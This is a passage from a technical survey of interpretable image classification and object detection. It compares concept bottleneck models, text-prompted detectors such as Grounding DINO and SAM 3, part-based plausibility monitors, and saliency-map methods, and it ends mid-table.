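An expert can write the rule by hand, as dermatologists did for the checklist, or a program can learn it from examples. Three recent systems learn it in different forms. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) presents OCB, which uses a linear score. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, use decision trees, and Dreossi, Dovier and colleagues, in *Explainable AI for Sperm Morphology*, use logical rules. None of the three puts boxes around the features themselves:

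| System | Form of the decision | What gets a box | Source of the feature values |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCB | Linear score | Whole objects | CLIP scores for the image and for each cropped object |
| Hoeffding models | Curves derived from trees | Nothing, or whole objects in aerial images | CLIP scores for the image or crop |
| Bull-sperm classifier | Logical rules | Whole sperm cells | Measurements and a user's answers |

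**Linear scores.** A linear score multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The checklist is a linear score with weights of 2 and 1. Its advantage is that each feature has a fixed weight, so a person can see how much the veil, for example, added to the score.

The disadvantage is that a feature's contribution can't depend on another feature. Suppose the answer should be "yes" if an image shows a dog or a car, but not both. With a cut-off at 0, the score must satisfy

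- neither: b ≤ 0
- dog only: b + w_dog > 0
- car only: b + w_car > 0
- both: b + w_dog + w_car ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives 2b + w_dog + w_car > 0, but adding the other two gives 2b + w_dog + w_car ≤ 0, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions.

This rule defines one of the ten classes in COCOLogic, a test set that accompanies OCB and sorts COCO photographs by combinations of objects. Another class, "Empty Seat", requires a couch or chair and no person. OCB calculates one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. This loosens the limit on a single score but doesn't make every combination easy to learn.

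OCB works in four steps:

1. A pretrained network proposes boxes around objects. A program discards boxes that are very small, very large, uncertain or near-duplicates, and keeps at most a set number.
2. SpLiCE, a method that uses CLIP to describe an image as a short list of weighted words, scores the whole image and each cropped object.
3. A program combines these scores into one list.
4. A linear layer predicts the class. This is the only part that needs training.

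On COCOLogic, a model that scored only the whole image was 58.8% accurate. Allowing it as many active features as OCB raised this to 60.0%. OCB reached 68.8% with boxes from Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, and 62.4% with boxes from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation network. Mask R-CNN was trained on COCO, the source of the test photographs, so the smaller gain with SAM better indicates how much boxes help when no specialised detector exists. Five of the ten classes make up 98% of the images, so these figures barely measure performance on the rare combinations.

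*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* also compares ways of combining the scores, with up to seven objects per image:

| Combination | Everyday objects (PASCAL VOC), mAP | COCOLogic, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| Sum | 83.0% | 65.4% |
| Count | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Sum and count | 85.7% | 60.2% |
| Concatenation | 82.6% | 62.2% |

Concatenation keeps a separate set of scores for each box and fills unused places with zeros. Only this method preserves which object had which feature, but the list of scores grows with the number of boxes, which makes the linear layer harder to train. The "count" adds one for the whole image and one for every crop with a score above zero, so a single pelican can be counted twice.

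More boxes didn't always improve accuracy. With the sum, accuracy on COCOLogic peaked at 68.8% with three objects and fell to 65.4% with ten. Faulty or duplicate boxes are especially harmful when a class depends on something being absent, because a single false "person" detection makes an empty seat count as occupied.

**Trees.** A decision tree asks about one input at a time, and the next question can depend on the answer. It handles the dog-or-car rule easily by first asking about the dog and then about the car. Bénard and colleagues use XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. A hundred trees are usually accurate but hard to read, so a second algorithm rewrites their sum as

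score = c + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each h is a curve that shows how one feature's score affects the result. The method keeps only the features with the largest effects and retrains the trees on those. It can also include terms for pairs of features, but the researchers left these out of their main tests.

The curves often stay flat, rise or fall steeply around one score, and then level off again, whereas a linear score has to use a straight line. The table shows accuracy, averaged over classes, when each class may use five or ten features on average:

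| Dataset | Linear, 5 features | Trees, 5 features | Linear, 10 features | Trees, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 57.5% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 70.4% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 83.0% | 86.4% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| CUB | 44.1% | 40.4% | 64.5% | 62.6% |
| ImageNet | 41.2% | 60.5% | 62.1% | 66.9% |

Trees have less of an advantage as the number of features grows, and on CUB the linear score did better. Bénard and colleagues attribute this to CUB's roughly 30 training images per species, which is closer to what a small project would have. Guessing gives 50% on Waterbirds, so even the better method was far from reliable with these image-level CLIP scores.

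With yes-or-no inputs, the curves have no advantage over straight lines, because each curve has only two points and a straight line can pass through any two. Without terms for pairs of features, the model is then exactly as flexible as a linear score and can't express the dog-or-car rule either.

The researchers also applied their method to a detector of vehicles, aircraft and boats in aerial images. They cropped each detected object twice, once tightly and once with ten times the width and height, and scored 73 features on the crops. With five features per class, the trees reproduced the detector's class for 90% of objects, compared with 67% for a linear score. For one car, the main positive features were the surrounding road and "white blurry shape on darker background". These features explain how the new model reproduces the detector's classes, but the detector may have used something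 else.

**Logical rules.** Dreossi and colleagues classify bull sperm as alive or dead, and as normal or having a minor or major anomaly. They trained YOLOv8 on microscope images to box whole cells and assign one of the six combinations, which it did with 82% accuracy. A separate program, FastLAS, learns rules such as these:

- If the redness is at most 386, the cell is alive.
- If the cell has a distal droplet (a small drop of fluid on the tail) and its box has a width-to-height ratio of at least 0.77, the anomaly is minor.

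The training examples for these rules came from boxes that people had drawn, although the paper's introduction describes the rules as learned from YOLO's predictions. A program measured the redness, area and proportions of each box and tried to trace the outline of the cell's head. No box marks the droplet or the tail's curl. A user answered questions about features that the program couldn't measure, such as whether the tail was curled.

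FastLAS searches for the set of rules with the lowest total penalty. Each example that the rules fail to explain adds 100. For the alive-or-dead task, each rule also adds 100, plus 1 for each condition. A rule with one condition therefore adds 101, so including it lowers the total only if it explains at least two more examples. This favours a few general rules over many that each fit a single cell.

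The rules were 70% accurate for anomalies and 62% accurate for whether a cell was alive or dead. The best of three standard methods (a decision tree, a random forest and a support vector machine) reached 58% on each task. All of them learned from only 12 cells per class in each training run, so these scores are not directly comparable with YOLO's. Poor measurement may also have lowered the accuracy of the alive-or-dead rule. Dead cells take up a red stain, but the program often measured redness over the whole cropped image instead of just the head.

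The finished application uses YOLO's answer as its decision and adds an explanation from the rules only if they give the same answer. The explanation therefore supports YOLO's answer but doesn't describe how YOLO reached it. When the two answers differ, the application ignores the one from the rules, although a warning might be more useful to the person checking the cell. Training YOLO to draw boxes around droplets, tails and heads would also improve the system, because a technician could then check each fact in a rule against a specific place in the image.

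### Information leakage through confidence scores

A confidence score can tell a classifier more than whether the feature is there. Suppose a "webbed foot" detector typically gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Near water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Webbed foot | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Foot without webbing | 0.40 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the webbed-foot detector is always right, but its exact scores also depend on whether there is water nearby. Suppose a second classifier uses only this score to tell wild mallards from farmyard ducks, and the training photographs show the mallards on lakes and the farmyard ducks on lawns. Both have webbed feet, so a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish them, but a cut-off of 0.85 can still separate every training photograph correctly. Someone reading the classifier's explanation would conclude that webbed feet distinguish the two kinds of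 duck, when the classifier is actually relying on the water.

This is information leakage about the class. A score can also leak information about another feature, and Bénard and colleagues show how a linear score encourages this. In their example, the correct result y depends on only one feature score, x₁, and is 0 until x₁ reaches 0.5:

y = 10 × (x₁ − 0.5) if x₁ > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

An irrelevant feature has a score x₂ that depends on x₁:

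x₂ = 1 − 2x₁ if x₁ < 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

A straight line can't follow the bend in y, but adding x₂ corrects it, because

y = 10 × (x₁ − 0.5) + 5x₂.

For x₁ = 0.2, x₂ is 0.6 and the result is −3 + 3 = 0, which is correct. In simulated data with some noise, the linear model explained about 80% of the variation in y with x₁ alone and 94% with both features. Adding x₂ made the model more accurate even though x₂ had no effect on y. The tree-based method explained 99% of the variation and gave x₂ almost no influence.

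They tested this on real datasets by adding a noisy copy of every feature, with the highest scores cut off. The copies added no useful information. With five features per class, copies still made up 78% of the features in the linear model for Waterbirds and 72% for CUB, compared with 0% and 24% for the tree-based method. They acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent leakage about the class.

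Thresholding each score to yes or no removes much of the extra information. With two features, a classifier then receives only four possible inputs, which can encode little else. In the duck example, both kinds of duck would have the same input, so the classifier would have to guess. Its accuracy would fall, correctly showing that webbed feet don't separate the two groups.

Thresholding doesn't remove leakage caused by the detector's own mistakes. If a detector finds webbed feet only near water, a "yes" for webbed feet still means that the image shows webbed feet near water.

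Yes-or-no values are also easier to correct. A doctor who sees streaks can change "no" to "yes", but she has no good way to decide whether a score of 0.48 should be 0.8 or 0.95. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, make a similar argument for their skin-lesion system, which thresholds CLIP-style scores and passes the names of the features to a language model for diagnosis. When they replaced the predicted features with the annotated ones, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on melanoma and accuracy on harmless moles) improved on all three datasets. Their system doesn't locate features, so a doctor correcting it has to find the evidence herself.

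Thresholding at 0.5 treats a score of 0.51 the same as 0.99 and the opposite of 0.49. In the checklist example, a streak box scoring 0.48 would be ignored, although a score so close to the threshold is a good reason to look again. How much accuracy is lost depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. The curves in Bénard and colleagues' study suggest that the loss is often small for very high or very low scores, where the score's effect on the result barely changes, and larger in between.

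A project can partly avoid this drawback by using yes-or-no values for the decision while showing the scores to the person who checks it. For example, the program could draw boxes with scores just below the threshold in a different colour. The doctor would then see the uncertain streaks, but the classifier couldn't use their exact scores to infer something else.

### Checking a detected object by its parts

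A system can also use features to check another detector's decision. A box labelled "person" should contain some of a person's parts, such as a head or an arm, and a box labelled "car" should contain wheels or windows. In 2023, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues built a monitor for self-driving cars based on this idea, described in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*.

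The monitor crops each detected object and scores ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars. A small network then predicts the class from these scores, and the monitor raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's. Like other concept bottleneck models, the monitor doesn't locate the parts within the crop.

On clean test images, the plain model was 89.3% accurate for people and 91.4% for cars. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added disturbances of medium strength. They then replaced its first layer with a colour-invariant filter, which turns the image into a map of edges that changes little with colour or lighting:

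| Test images | Person, plain | Person, with filter | Car, plain | Car, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Brighter | 33.9% | 85.7% | 64.9% | 88.8% |
| Fog | 34.6% | 84.7% | 69.4% | 87.3% |
| Snow | 35.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 77.9% |
| Sensor noise | 34.3% | 65.5% | 42.1% | 74.6% |

The filter lowers results on clean images by one or two percentage points and prevents most of the drop caused by brightness and fog. However, the plain model's results for people lie between 33% and 35% for all nine disturbances in the study, which is odd because a brighter image and heavy noise are very different problems. The model may have been giving the same wrong answer whenever an image differed from its training images.

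A filter like this suits features defined by shape, such as wheels or webbed feet. It would be a poor choice for "orange legs" or a blue-white veil, because it removes the colour that defines them.

Recognising clean crops is easier than catching a detector's errors. The researchers first looked for "hallucinated" objects, which are boxes that don't overlap any annotated object of the same class. On COCO, the monitor caught only 4% of YOLOv5's hallucinated people and 12% of its hallucinated cars. The researchers checked more than 50 of the missed cases, and most were errors in the annotations, such as real people whom nobody had boxed. The monitor was right not to flag those, so its true recall was probably higher.

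They also tested it on road scenes from another dataset, KITTI, with a different detector. Here, errors included boxes that overlapped a real object too little:

| Object | Training | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Original | 96% | 7% |
| Car | Fine-tuned on this detector's errors | 81% | 56% |
| Pedestrian | Original | 83% | 1% |
| Pedestrian | Fine-tuned on this detector's errors | 72% | 95% |

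Keser and colleagues explain that parts are a poor test of whether a box is in the right place. A crop that shows half a person could come from a misplaced box, or from a correct box around someone standing behind a tree. Fine-tuning raised recall greatly, but its new labels recorded only whether each detection was an error, not which parts were visible. The network could therefore have learned to recognise typical errors without its "head" and "wheel" scores still showing whether those parts were visible. Testing the part scores again after fine-tuning would show whether an alarm such as "no head, no arms" still means that the head and arms are not visible.

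## Can detectors prompted with text replace hand-drawn boxes?

A text-prompted detector searches a photograph for whatever a phrase describes, so someone who types "webbed foot" can get boxes without drawing any. This can save much of the work of annotating training images when the phrase describes something common. The detector works less well for specialist features, and people still have to draw the boxes used for testing.

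### How a phrase becomes a box

*Grounding DINO* (2023) extends DINO, an improved version of the transformer detector DETR, so that a phrase takes the place of a fixed list of feature names. Given a photograph of a mallard and the phrase "webbed foot", it works in five steps:

1. One network turns the photograph into lists of numbers that describe its regions, and another turns the phrase into a list of numbers for each word or part of a word.
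2. Further layers exchange information between the two, so each region's description comes to depend on the phrase.
3. The regions that best match the phrase become the starting points for DETR-style object queries.
4. Each query collects more information from the photograph and the phrase, then outputs a box and its own list of numbers, q.
5. The detector compares q with the numbers t for each word:

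score = 1 / (1 + e^(−q·t))

Here q·t means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the lists had only two numbers each, say q = (2, 1) and t = (1.5, −0.5), then q·t would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the score would be 0.92.

An ordinary detector has one output for each name in its training data. A text-prompted detector compares each box with numbers computed from a phrase, so a user can change the phrase without retraining. But the published code uses the best-matching word's score as the box's confidence, so a crow's foot could score well for "webbed foot" just by matching "foot".

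Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe a newer system from Meta that also outlines each object pixel by pixel. It accepts a short noun phrase, boxes around examples, or both. SAM 3 splits the score for each query into two parts:

score = P(query matches, if the feature is present) × P(feature is present)

The second part is computed from the whole image and is the same for every query. If a query fits the mallard's foot with a probability of 0.9, but the model gives "webbed foot" only a 0.5 chance of being in the photograph, the final score is 0.45. Carion and colleagues added this part because context helps with recognition, and it raised their main accuracy score from 50.7 to 52.2. It also means that the lake can directly raise the score of every "webbed foot" box.

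*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (September 2026) lists SAM 3 as the newest of Meta's Segment Anything models and describes the series as widely used in medical image analysis and autonomous driving. SAM 3 needs to process each photograph only once, no matter how many phrases the user tries.

### Attributes and the limits of a phrase

Carion and colleagues score SAM 3 with a measure that combines location and presence:

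cgF1 = 100 × F1 × MCC

F1 covers only images that contain the thing described. MCC measures how well the model's yes-or-no answers about presence match the truth, from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. Three people annotated every test image, which also gives a human score for comparison. The table shows three of the seven groups of test images:

| Test images | SAM 3 | SAM 3 with a separate presence check | People |
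|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded scenes | 60.3 | 61.3 | 70.4 |
| Food and drink | 56.1 | 67.6 | 78.3 |
| Attributes | 54.2 | 71.1 | 80.2 |
| All seven groups | 54.0 | 61.2 | 72.8 |

SAM 3 is 10 points behind people in crowded scenes and 26 points behind on attributes. A presence check by a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on human judgements closes about two thirds of the gap on attributes. Much of SAM 3's difficulty with attributes is therefore in judging whether anything in the image fits the phrase.

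Training on phrases that name things absent from an image also helps. For each training image, the researchers added up to 30 phrases that an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly matched to something in it. In a smaller training run, this raised MCC from 0.44 to 0.68 and left F1 almost unchanged. A project that trains its own detector can use photographs of lookalikes for the same purpose.

None of the seven groups is devoted to parts of objects, so these scores don't show how well SAM 3 would box a bird's foot. SAM 3 also handles only simple noun phrases with one or two attributes, so a prompt can't include the annotators' full definition, such as their rules about lobed toes or where the box should end.

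Adding more detail to the text prompt may make detection worse. Kim, Karker and colleagues (2025), in *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions*, asked six people to help a text-prompted detector find fighter jets among other aircraft in 75 images. Everyone started with "a jet plane" and added visual details, such as "small trapezoidal wings", over three rounds. Average mAP was 0.7% below its starting value after the first round, 3.4% below after the second and 6.7% below after the third.

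In each round, at least one person's wording beat the original, but nobody could have known which without annotated images. Having people reject irrelevant concepts worked better. The researchers showed them a list of concepts that CLIP, the network that matches images with text, associated with the phrase. A program then subtracted 0.3 times the average of the rejected concepts' numbers from the phrase's numbers, which raised mAP by 13% to 17%. Everyone rejected the same concepts, though, so this is one result on 41 fighter jets, not six.

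Example boxes can convey what a phrase leaves out. When Carion and colleagues gave SAM 3 one correct box in each COCO image instead of a phrase, AP rose from 58.8 to 76.8. Some of that gain may come from the supplied box itself, if the score also counts the object in it. SAM 3 searches for further examples only in the same image, so one box could save an annotator from drawing well over a hundred others in a microscope image full of cells, but only one other when labeling the feet in a photograph of a duck.

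### Specialist features and a few boxes

Carion and colleagues also tested SAM 3 on Roboflow100-VL, the set of 100 varied datasets on which RF-DETR was compared with YOLO, and on ODinW13, which has 13 more ordinary datasets. They prompted the model with each dataset's label names, then fine-tuned it on a small sample. The "10-shot" columns show results with about ten annotated examples per class.

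| Model | ODinW13, phrase only | ODinW13, 10-shot | Roboflow100-VL, phrase only | Roboflow100-VL, 10-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | – | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| Grounding DINO (small version) | 49.7 | – | 15.7 | 33.7 |
| SAM 3 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 15.2 | 36.5 |

On the specialist datasets, ten examples per class more than doubled the AP of both detectors. Gemini, a general-purpose model given the examples in its prompt, did slightly worse with them. Better phrases might have raised the scores without examples, because some dataset labels are obscure. But Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 does poorly on unfamiliar specialist terms, such as medical terms and types of aircraft, and on unusual images, such as thermal ones.

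Training on more boxes improves results further. RF-DETR averaged 61.7 on Roboflow100-VL after training on the full training sets, far above SAM 3's 36.5 with ten examples. *BlueGlass* (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, 2025) compared Grounding DINO with a DINO detector fine-tuned on each test dataset. For people in city streets, AP was 22.1 for Grounding DINO and 66.4 for the fine-tuned detector. The gap was much smaller on the everyday objects in COCO, where AP was 48.5 for Grounding DINO and 58.3 for the fine-tuned detector. These training sets were large, so the results don't show how well a detector would do with only a few hundred boxes.

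A small amount of human labeling also helps when the labels have no locations. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) combined labels from a vision-language model with human labels for as little as 1% of the images. The resulting features were more accurate than those of CBMs that relied on the vision-language model alone.

A project could first prompt a detector with the phrase "webbed foot", which takes minutes. If the boxes are poor, annotating even ten examples of each kind of foot and fine-tuning the detector on them is likely to help more than rewording the phrase.

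### Three ways to use the boxes

The simplest use is to run the text-prompted detector on every new photograph, which requires no training but is slow. Nandigramwar and colleagues measured 8.3 images per second for Grounding DINO and 71.5 for YOLOv8. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, an expensive data-centre graphics card. That is fast enough for a collection of bird photographs, but a battery-powered camera trap would need a smaller detector.

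A second use is to propose boxes for people to correct. This suits a detector that finds most objects but also draws many wrong boxes, because deleting a wrong box is usually quicker than finding and drawing a missing one. On a dataset of street scenes, Grounding DINO had a higher average recall than the fine-tuned DINO (59.4 vs. 55.6) despite a much lower AP (23.8 vs. 35.9).

The time saved may still be modest. Carion and colleagues timed annotators who outlined unfamiliar kinds of food and drink:

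| Procedure | Phrase matches something | Phrase matches nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outline everything from scratch | 236 s | 71 s | 90 s |
| People start from SAM 3's outlines | 205 s | 70 s | 86 s |
| People check the outlines first, then correct the failures | 207 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| Language models do the checking, people correct the failures | 152 s | 6 s | 23 s |

The last column looks impressive because 88.5% of the phrases matched nothing in the image. When something did match, SAM 3's outlines cut annotation time by only 13%, and automatic checking raised the saving to 36%. A project that annotates mostly photographs with visible feet should expect savings closer to these. Boxes are also quicker to draw than outlines, so there is less time to save. For video, proposals and checks made the work 40% slower, but annotators marked 9% more objects, probably because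 the proposals showed them objects they would have missed.

The third use is to label a whole training set automatically and train a smaller detector on it. Carion and colleagues tested automatic labels by training SAM 3 without food and drink data, then fine-tuning it on three sets of labels. SAM 3's raw labels helped a little. Labels checked by language models helped much more and, with enough data, nearly matched labels that people had checked and corrected. This worked well only when they mixed in other high-quality data. They trained another copy of SAM 3, so a small YOLO model might benefit less.

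To label unfamiliar foods, they prompted SAM 3 with broader categories that it already handled well. A bird project could do the same by prompting for "bird foot" and asking someone who knows birds to sort the boxes into webbed and unwebbed feet.

### VLG-CBM: using boxes as feature labels

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, use Grounding DINO to label features for a concept bottleneck model. The process has four steps:

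1. A language model lists visual features for each class.
2. Grounding DINO searches each training image for the features listed for that image's class. A program keeps boxes with a confidence above 0.15 and drops features that it never finds anywhere.
3. A layer on top of an existing image network learns to predict which features have a box. Some training images are crops of a single box, labelled with that feature alone.
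4. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the feature scores.

The second step removes features that a photograph can't show, such as "loud music", which appeared in an earlier method's list. It also makes the labels depend on the class. If "flat bill" is on the list for mallards but not for another duck, Grounding DINO never searches for it on the other duck, and the training data records it as absent.

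The researchers compared class accuracy with that of three methods that get feature scores from CLIP without boxes. They limited each model to an average of five features per class, because a model with many features can be accurate even if the features mean nothing. They proved this for randomly chosen features. If the image network outputs d numbers and the model has k random features, an upper limit on the average error shrinks in proportion to 1 − k/d and reaches zero at k = d. The table therefore includes a layer with random features:

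| Method | CUB birds, CLIP network | ImageNet, CLIP network | CUB birds, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 25.4% | 18.0% | 68.9% |
| LM4CV | 3.6% | 3.8% | – |
| LaBo | 42.0% | 24.3% | – |
| Label-free CBM | 31.4% | 52.9% | 53.5% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 59.7% | 75.8% |

VLG-CBM was clearly the most accurate. But in the last column, random features beat the label-free CBM by 15 points and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM. The ResNet-18 had already learned to classify CUB's birds, so a high score there is weak evidence that the features are good.

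The positions of the boxes contributed almost nothing to class accuracy. The model uses positions only to make the crops, and accuracy on CUB was 75.7% without crops and 75.8% with the best proportion of crops. The boxes also did not noticeably reduce reliance on the background, since VLG-CBM and an ordinary classifier both scored 69.8% on Waterbirds. This fits the masking test described earlier, in which VLG-CBM's feature scores hardly changed when researchers covered the relevant part.

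Srivastava and colleagues checked Grounding DINO's labels against CUB's attribute labels:

| Confidence threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.15 | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| 0.20 | 71.2% | 87.1% |

More than a quarter of the positive labels were wrong. Raising the threshold removed correct labels without improving precision, so the confidence scores in this range did not help find the errors. The check also tested only whether the feature was in the image, not whether the box was in the right place.

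The researchers also asked people to compare the five features that contributed most to a VLG-CBM prediction with the top five from the label-free CBM. On a scale where 3 means equally reasonable and 5 strongly favours VLG-CBM, the average was 3.33. This is a slight preference for VLG-CBM's lists of features, but it doesn't measure the quality of the boxes.

### iTRACE: features for a game-playing agent

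*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents iTRACE, which automates more of the process. One of its three tests is an Atari game in which a skier must pass between pairs of poles.

1. Given some frames from the game, GPT-4o lists features that matter for playing it, such as the horizontal positions of the skier and of the next two poles. The researchers repeated this 50 times and kept the most common answer.
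2. SAM, the first Segment Anything model, divides frames into regions without naming them. A vision-language model then names the regions in a few example frames.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes 50 programs that calculate the features from the regions. The researchers ran them on 100 frames, grouped the programs that gave identical results and chose one from the largest group.
4. The chosen program labels 10,000 frames, and a small network learns to predict the same values directly from the image, about 20,000 times faster.
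5. A decision tree learns by trial and error which action to take.

The agent scored nearly as well as a network trained directly on the images, and better than a less readable network that used the same features. On most yes-or-no features, the small network's output matched the program's at least 95% of the time.

This agreement shows that the network copied the program well, but the program could be wrong. In some of the example frames, the vision-language model had labelled a speck of noise as "skier" and the real skier as only part of a skier. Choosing the most common result doesn't rule out such errors, because many programs can make the same mistake.

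The game score is a partial check, since it doesn't depend on the language models. If the skier's position had been random, the agent would have played badly. But if every position were ten pixels too far left, the tree could learn different thresholds and play just as well. Someone would have to compare the reported positions with the frames to notice the offset.

### Why the test boxes have to come from people

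The same problem arises when a text-prompted detector labels both the training images and the test images. Suppose the test photographs show 100 webbed feet and 100 feet without webbing, and the text-prompted detector puts "webbed foot" boxes on 95 of the webbed feet and 40 of the others. A smaller detector trained on its labels learns the same mistakes.

| Boxes used as the correct answer | Precision | Recall |
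|---|---|---|
| The text-prompted detector's | 135 / 135 = 100% | 135 / 135 = 100% |
| People's | 95 / 135 = 70% | 95 / 100 = 95% |

The first row measures only how well one detector imitates the other. Boxes from a third model would be a better check, but models trained on similar images and captions may share the same errors. Disagreements between models are useful for finding photographs to inspect, but models that agree may all be wrong.

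People can correct proposed boxes for training images, but for test images it is safer to have them draw the boxes without seeing any proposals. Otherwise they may accept a box that is slightly too large, or see three boxes and not look for a fourth foot. For some of SAM 3's test datasets, SAM 2 turned existing boxes into outlines. The boxes can still be used to test whether SAM 3 finds the right objects, but the outlines give SAM 3 an advantage wherever it tends to outline objects the way SAM 2 does.

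The number of test boxes depends on how precise the answer needs to be. If recall is p, the number of features needed to estimate it to within h either way is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h².

If recall is about 90%, estimating it takes 35 feet for a margin of error of 10 percentage points and 138 for 5 points. Comparing recall near water and on land takes about 60 feet in each group. So 140 webbed feet, half near water and half on land, would be enough for both. Another 140 feet without webbing, split the same way, would show how often the detector mistakes them for webbed feet. As far as possible, each foot should come from a different bird.

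Drawing 280 boxes at 42 seconds each takes a little over three hours, or six and a half hours of combined work if two people draw them independently. A better text-prompted detector doesn't reduce the number of boxes needed, because the margin of error depends on how many features people have checked. A project should choose both its phrase and its confidence threshold on separate validation images.

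## What can a correctly placed box fail to show?

If a detector's box matches the one a person drew, the detector has marked the right place, but the match can't show which pixels it used. Model C, for example, boxed webbed feet correctly, but only near water. A match also can't show whether the named features are the ones that matter for the task, or whether another network uses them.

### Context outside the box

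Nobody can tell why a detector put a box on a foot by reading its millions of weights. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces L-CRP, a method for finding out whether a detector uses an object's surroundings. L-CRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which Furby and colleagues used on CBMs. It calculates each pixel's relevance separately for each channel, a part of a layer that responds to roughly one kind of pattern, and so produces one heatmap per channel. To work out what a channel responds to, the researchers look at the images where it contributed most.

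They then calculate a context score for each channel:

C = relevance outside the object's box / all relevance

The score C includes only relevance that supports the detection, and it is averaged over many images. If a channel that responds to ripples had 80% of its relevance on the lake and 20% inside the foot's box, C would be 0.8.

In a YOLOv6 model trained on COCO, channels that responded to dogs helped to detect frisbees. Dreyer and colleagues confirmed this by painting the dog out of a photograph, after which the model missed the frisbee. They also switched off the dog channels while leaving photographs unchanged. This lowered the frisbee score by about 6% when a dog was present and made no significant difference when there was none. The second test is a useful check on the first because it can't introduce traces of editing. But the drop was small, so the frisbee itself probably provided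 most of the evidence in most photographs.

A detector seems to rely more on context that was more reliable during training. In COCO, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Switching off "person" channels affected surfboard detections more than switching off "surfboard" channels affected person detections. In some photographs, switching off three background channels made the surfboard detection disappear.

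**D-RISE.** L-CRP needs access to the inside of the network. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which needs only the detector's outputs. It works in four steps:

1. A program makes about 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a 16 × 16 grid in which every cell has an even chance of being hidden, and the program then enlarges and smooths it to fit the photograph.
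2. The detector processes each masked photograph.
3. For each one, the program finds the box most similar to the original detection.
4. It multiplies each mask by that similarity and adds up the results. Pixels that were usually visible when the detection survived end up brightest.

The similarity has three parts:

similarity = IoU × class similarity × objectness

Class similarity compares the probabilities assigned to each name, and objectness is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. Suppose that under one mask the best box has values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, which multiply to a similarity of 0.50. Under a mask that hides the foot, the values might be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, for a similarity of 0.01. The first mask counts about fifty times as much as the second.

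Averaging the maps over many images revealed that the detector had learned to use the tap to detect sinks, a cue the researchers hadn't looked for. COCO's annotators had left the tap out of the sink's box, but the area above the box was often bright. Other maps highlighted ski poles for skis, and the surroundings of a television that the detector had labelled "microwave".

Small features are difficult for this method. In a 1,000 × 600 pixel photograph, each cell of a 16 × 16 grid covers about 63 × 38 pixels, and the mallard's foot measures 60 × 50. The map might separate the foot from the lake, but not the webbing from the toes. A finer grid needs more masks, and 5,000 masks took 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN.

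D-RISE also combines the position and the name in one map. *DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) instead makes one map for the name and one for each of the box's four coordinates. Separate maps would suit the webbed-foot detector, which may find feet by their shape and name them by their surroundings. If it does, the coordinate maps would be bright on the foot and the name map would be bright on the lake. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) adapts D-RISE to YOLOv8, focusing on position and objectness. If the similarity score ignores names, it could stay the same when a mask changes "webbed foot" to "foot without webbing", and the map would miss the error that matters most here.

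**How reliable the maps are.** A heatmap can look convincing without showing what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared maps from trained classifiers with maps from copies that had random weights. A reliable method should give very different maps for the two, but some widely used methods didn't. Petsiuk and colleagues ran this test on D-RISE, and its maps became unintelligible with random weights.

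In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the same test to three detectors and four gradient-based methods. They scored each combination out of 7 by how clearly the map changed. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with every method and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with two of the methods but only 1 with the other two, whose maps showed a checkerboard pattern. The researchers conclude that the detector matters more than the method, but the method clearly mattered for Faster R-CNN. They judged the maps by eye on only 15 images, so a project should repeat the test on its own detector.

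Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, review methods of this kind and collect scores on three measures. Deletion removes the brightest pixels first and measures how quickly the detection weakens, so a low score is good. Insertion adds the brightest pixels to an empty image and measures how quickly the detection appears, so a high score is good. The third measure is the share of the heatmap that lies on the object. These are some of their figures for a YOLOv5 model on COCO:

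| Method | Share on the object | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
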